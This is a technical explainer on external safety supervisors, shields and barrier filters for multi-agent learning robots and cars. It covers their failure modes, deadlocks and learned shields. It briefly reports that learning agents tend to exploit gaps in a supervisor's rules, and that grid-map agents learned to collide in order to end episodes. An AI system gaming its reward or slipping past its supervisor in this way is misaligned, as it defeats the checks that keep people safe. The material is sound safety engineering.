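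In return, the team no longer needs a central computer or a fast connection between robots. Designers can still keep part of the protection without them. Gadipudi and colleagues divide each pair's barrier condition into two halves, one for each robot. They proved that no two velocity-controlled robots will collide if every robot keeps its violation of its half below αρ/2 for every pair. Each robot can calculate its violations from its own observations. The researchers plan to monitor these violations to find out where a policy needs more training. However, monitoring alone would not prevent a collision, and a monitor that also corrected the robot's action would be a supervisor.

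Training a policy to manage without a supervisor is worthwhile even if the supervisor stays. After learning to avoid corrections, Yang and colleagues' robot was just as successful with its filter on, and it was far safer if the filter failed. A designer who can accept a small, measured collision rate may prefer to remove the supervisor and avoid the overhead of running it, but the supervisor has to stay if the constraint must hold at every step.

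## When does an external supervisor fail?

A supervisor that runs at every step can still let agents crash. Its safety proof assumes that the model and the safety rule are correct, that sensor readings are accurate, that messages arrive on time and that the other agents cooperate. It also assumes that the system starts in a safe state and that the computer finishes each calculation in time. If any of these assumptions is false, the proof does not apply to the real system. Even if they all hold, the agents may stay safe without reaching their goals.

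### A wrong model

Suppose a shield with a braking backup assumes that a car can brake at 6 m/s². At 10 m/s, the shield starts braking about 9.3 m from an obstacle, as in the earlier example. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

Designers can protect against such errors by using a pessimistic model. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, simulated robots that cross a shared zone along straight corridors. Their safety rule assumes that a robot brakes at only 30 per cent of full strength, which raises the assumed stopping distance at 3 m/s from 1.3 m to 4.4 m. The longer distance makes weak brakes less dangerous, but it also means the robots need more room.

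On real machines, the model and the sensors are usually both slightly wrong. In a test from *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot used a barrier filter to avoid pedestrians. Model errors and sensor noise briefly pushed the safety margin below zero, but the robot hit nobody because the required distance included a buffer. Two other filters failed to prevent a collision in the same scenario. This single demonstration doesn't show how often a buffer of this size is enough.

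*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a wrong model can also lead a filter to change actions in an inconsistent direction. It proposes a network that learns how safe each action is, so that the filter no longer has to predict the next state with a model.

### A rule with gaps

A safety rule can fail because of one wrong number. The rule used by Rostomyan and colleagues allows at most one robot's centre inside a circle around the crossing. For robots that have stopped, this prevents contact only if the circle's radius is greater than

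d / sin(ψ/2),

where d is the radius of a robot and ψ is the angle between the corridors. For robots with a radius of 1 m and corridors at right angles, the circle needs a radius of more than 1.41 m. If a designer chose 1.2 m, two robots could obey the rule by stopping at the edge of the circle, where their centres would be only 1.7 m apart. Since each robot is 2 m wide, they would already have collided.

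A supervisor's rules can also be correct but incomplete. The filter that Xu and colleagues tested at the roundabout had no rule about who should give way, so an entering car could make another brake sharply. Learning agents are likely to find such gaps, because training favours any action that earns more reward and gets past the supervisor.

### False readings and late messages

Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the vision system doesn't report a pedestrian, the shield has no basis for blocking an action that would hit them.

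Smaller errors in the estimated state can also make a supervisor fail. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) compares two kinds of filter designed to tolerate such errors. Filters that work from a single estimate tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Filters that account for a set of possible states become too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer around an obstacle.

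A supervisor can fail if it receives another car's position late. At 20 m/s, the car travels 30 m during a delay of 1.5 seconds. Engineers can include the delay in the game from which they compute a shield, so that the shield accounts for everything the other car may have done in the meantime. In driving simulations from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), such shields prevented every collision at delays of up to 1.5 seconds. With longer delays, they intervened earlier and kept control for longer.

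Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how a shield performs when it ignores communication delay. They trained policies in a simulator and then ran them on one-tenth-scale cars. Messages between these cars took 10 to 20 milliseconds, but the researchers put the delay on public road networks at 50 to 200 milliseconds. Their barrier filter keeps larger margins to allow for outdated information.

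| Method | Collisions in simulation, messages two steps late | Collisions on a small track with two obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and shield that allow for delay | 2 | 0 |
| Policy trained with random noise | 10 | 5 |
| Policy and shield that ignore delay | 15 | 2 |
| Policy that allows for delay, no shield | 42 | 3 |

The simulation counts appear to be totals for 50 test episodes. Most of the collisions under the shield disappeared when it allowed for delay, but two remained, even though the researchers describe the shield as a formal guarantee. In simulation, the shield that ignored delay also did worse than a policy trained with random noise in its observations.

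### Agents that don't cooperate

Many filters rely on the other agents to filter their actions too. In the earlier example, two robots face each other on a line, 3 m apart, and must stay at least 1 m apart. Each may drive at half the permitted closing speed, so each is limited to 0.5 m/s at first. If one robot ignores its limit and drives at 1 m/s while the other approaches at its own limit, they come within 1 m of each other after about 1.6 seconds.

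Choi and colleagues give a second version of their filter for this case. It plans for the worst action the other agent could take. In the example, a robot 3 m away from another that might drive at 1 m/s is not allowed to approach at all. At 2 m, it has to back away at 0.5 m/s, which is impossible if there is a wall behind it.

In a larger team, one safety condition may depend on several agents' actions when the designer controls only some of those agents. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reconstructs the barrier condition for teams in which the uncontrolled agents' actions are completely unknown.

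An agent can also stop cooperating because it has broken down. In one simulation by Rostomyan and colleagues, the robot with priority failed 10 m from the centre of the crossing and braked as hard as it could. The other robot, which had been giving way, then went first. When the failure happened inside the conflict zone instead, the other robot stopped at the edge of the zone. The broken robot came to a halt in both cases, so the results don't cover a robot that can no longer brake.

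### Bad starts and slow answers

A supervisor's guarantee is proved by induction from a safe state, so it does not cover a system that is already in an unsafe one. For example, a car driving at 10 m/s needs 8.3 m to stop. If another car pulls out and stalls 5 m ahead, no supervisor can prevent a collision by braking alone. Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to define a fallback for these states, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available. A system can also leave the certified states without a collision, as an earlier backup filter sometimes did in tests by Xu and colleagues.

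Slow computation has much the same effect as a late message. A car at 10 m/s travels 1 m in 100 milliseconds, so a correction that takes longer than that to compute is meant for a position more than 1 m behind the car. Xu and colleagues' central filter took longer than 100 milliseconds with 20 or more vehicles. Rostomyan and colleagues' controller averaged 1.4 milliseconds for two robots, but a hard guarantee depends on the slowest calculation.

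### Safe but stuck

A safety rule specifies what must not happen but does not ensure progress, as with the two filtered robots that tried to swap places on a line. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, proved that two robots with barrier filters can block each other for ever. The robots drive straight towards each other, and each has its goal beyond the other's starting point. At first, both drive freely. Then one filter begins to slow its robot, and later the other does the same. From that moment, the distance between the robots is

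D(t) = √((D₀² − Dₛ²)·e^(−γt) + Dₛ²),

where D₀ is the distance when both filters have become active, Dₛ is the required distance, and γ sets how fast the margin may shrink. If D₀ is 3 m, Dₛ is 1 m and γ is 1 per second, the robots are 1.03 m apart after five seconds. They keep getting closer to 1 m without reaching it, and their speeds fall towards zero.

The robots get stuck because each filter removes only the motion that would bring its robot too close to the other. Each robot's goal lies in exactly the same direction as the other robot, so no sideways motion remains to take it around. Making one robot more aggressive doesn't help, since the proof holds however strongly each robot heads for its goal.

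Perfect alignment is rare on real machines. Sensor noise made it so hard to produce with two robots that Grover and colleagues began that experiment with the robots already in a deadlock. But three real robots deadlocked on their own and stayed stuck until a person intervened. The number of possible deadlocked arrangements also grows, from 1 with two robots to 4 with three and 18 with four.

Deadlock can also lead to accidents. In a long simulation from *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), vehicles got stuck under every barrier method tested. They eventually drifted outside the range of states used to evaluate the barriers and collided.

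### Breaking a deadlock

A small random push can free two blocked robots, but Grover and colleagues warn that they may get stuck again because the filter that caused the deadlock takes back control. In their method, the usual filter runs until the robots have almost stopped while still far from their goals. The robots then circle each other at exactly the required distance until they have changed places, and each drives to its goal. The researchers proved that two robots following this method reach their goals without another deadlock, and they tested a version for three robots on real machines.

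Other methods temporarily change what the agents are trying to do. In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, blocked vehicles turn away from each other, and the filter still checks every turn. When a team stalls in a narrow passage, *FORMULA* (2026) shifts the robots' target positions in the formation. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) adjusts the robots' velocities, but its proof assumes that no two robots have the same velocity.

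Rostomyan and colleagues instead prevent deadlocks by giving the robots unequal priorities. A central controller chooses accelerations that stay close to what each robot wants, while also taking account of a table of yielding preferences and a safety condition. For two robots with accelerations u₁ and u₂, the controller tries to keep this term low:

uₘ(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂).

Here uₘ is the strongest braking, a negative number, and the q values are the preferences. If q₁₂ is larger than q₂₁, the term is lower when robot 1 accelerates more than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to go first. In simulation, swapping the two preferences reversed the order.

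When both robots are standing still, changing their acceleration has no immediate effect on the safety margin. Their preferences then determine how they move, and at least one robot sets off. For larger teams, the proof requires that one robot has priority over all the others and that every stationary robot's preference is to move. The proof rules out a permanent standstill but doesn't limit how long crossing can take.

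This is in effect a right-of-way rule, like the one that removed the dangerous equilibrium at the junction, but it works without learning. It needs a central controller that knows every robot's state. Garg and colleagues, in their 2023 survey, listed combining provable safety with guaranteed progress as an open problem, especially for agents that see only part of the state.

### The limits of local observation

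If agents can't communicate, no program can correctly determine, for every model and safety rule, whether local shields can enforce the rule. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024) explains that whether local observations are enough for safety is undecidable in general, citing a proof that Tripakis published in 2004.

A puzzle with numbered tiles helps to explain why. Each tile has one string of letters on top and another on the bottom:

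| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab |
| 2 | ba | a |

Suppose a machine has two modes, and the agents must eventually act differently in each. The machine plays a sequence of tiles. One agent sees only the tile numbers. The other sees only the letters, with no gaps between tiles. The letters come from the top of each tile in the first mode and from the bottom in the second. If the machine plays tile 1 and then tile 2, the first agent sees "1, 2" and the second sees "aba" in both modes. Even if the agents shared what they saw, they would not know which mode the machine was in.

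Deciding whether a given set of tiles allows such an ambiguous sequence is known as Post's correspondence problem, and no algorithm can solve it for every set. A computer can check all sequences up to some length, but if none of them is ambiguous, a longer one still might be. A program that could always determine whether the agents' observations were sufficient would also solve this problem, so no such program can exist. Local shields face a further difficulty because their agents can't share their observations.

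This doesn't make it impossible to protect a particular team. At the junction, fixed time slots work even if the cars can't see each other. Restricted versions of the problem are also solvable:

- If every agent sees everything relevant to safety, software can compute a central shield and split it.
- If the agents see different things but engineers have a model, a SAT solver can search for shields with a limited memory, although more memory makes the search slower.
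- If every run has a fixed maximum length, a computer could in principle try every combination of shields, although there are usually far too many.

### Does a supervisor only move the design problem?

Garg and colleagues observe that shielding shifts complexity from the algorithm to the user, who must first construct a valid shield. A designer who can't write a good reward may not be able to write a good rule or model either, since choosing the wrong radius for the circle is the same kind of mistake as choosing the wrong weight for a penalty.

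But engineers can check a rule separately from the policy. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the safety specification does not depend on what the agent is trying to learn. Checks of the rule and the model stay valid if developers retrain the policy or replace the learning algorithm. Engineers can also audit a reward function, as Knox and colleagues did for driving, but even a perfect audit would not show what the trained policy will do.

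An external supervisor works best against physical harms that engineers can define by positions, speeds or voltages. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that shielding requires a problem that people understand well and can state clearly. "Drive considerately" does not define a set of forbidden states, so the designer has to replace it with something measurable, such as a minimum time gap between vehicles. The supervisor then enforces that substitute even where it differs from what the designer meant. Rewards have the same weakness, but a proof that the supervisor enforces the substitute can make the substitute look more trustworthy than it is.

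### Run-time assurance

Engineers also supervise complex controllers that involve no learning, an approach called run-time assurance. In one version, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine until a monitor detects that the machine is about to leave the states from which a simple, trusted controller can recover. The simple controller then takes over. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the simple controller, so engineers do not have to verify the complex one. Könighofer and colleagues mention Simplex designs as another way to guarantee safety in continuous systems.

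Model predictive shielding follows the same pattern, with braking as the trusted manoeuvre. Smith and colleagues also stop a car if its filter finds no safe action. Stopping is a convenient backup on an empty road, but a stationary car on a motorway can be a hazard. Aircraft often need a different backup. A small drone may be able to land, but the air taxis in Choi and colleagues' simulations had to keep flying. In a team, the backups must also be safe in combination, because two aircraft that each turn away from a third may turn towards each other.

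### Learning the shield

If engineers can't supply a rule or a model, the agents can try to learn a shield from experience. The learned shield developed by Melcer and colleagues needs only a signal that marks each violation when it happens. A neural network gives each of agent i's actions a score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the agent may take any action with a score above 0.5. Training combines these scores into an estimate of whether a joint action is safe:

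F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ)).

The target for F is 1 if the joint action is safe and close to 0 if it is not. At the junction, F has to be close to 0 for (go, go), so at least one car, say car B, must have a low score for "go". The joint action (yield, go) is safe even though B's shield now forbids it, so the additional network D gives that joint action a high score. Without D, training would push B's score for "go" back up. The design also scales each agent's scores so that its best action always gets 1, so every agent has at least one allowed action.

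Melcer and colleagues tested the method on a grid map and in two kitchens from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, with ten training runs for each. In all three settings, unsafe actions per episode fell to zero during training. In the kitchens, agents without a shield were still colliding late in training, while agents with a large collision penalty failed to learn a useful policy. Agents with the learned shield earned almost as much reward as the unshielded ones. On the grid map, agents at first learned to collide immediately, because ending the episode avoided the small penalty for each further step. The learned shield soon prevented this.

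These gains come without a strict guarantee. The shield learns from violations, so some have to happen first, and the proof applies only if the network has correctly learned which joint actions are unsafe. The method also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that every state has a safe action, but a car going too fast to stop in time has none.

Learning the shield and the policy together also caused numerical errors. A policy sometimes came to favour one action about 10²⁰⁰ times as strongly as the next, and if the shield then banned that action, the resulting update was large enough to cause these errors. The researchers had to limit how strongly a policy could favour any action.

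For single agents, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) replace the strict guarantee with a limit on expected cost in *ProSh*. The agent has a risk budget, and a shield uses a learned estimate of future costs to keep the agent within that budget on average. They prove an upper bound on the expected cost that holds throughout training, but the bound is looser when the estimate is less accurate. Improving such estimates takes experience. As *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an agent has to explore to learn a model for its shield, but exploring without a reliable shield can cause the violations that the shield is supposed to prevent.
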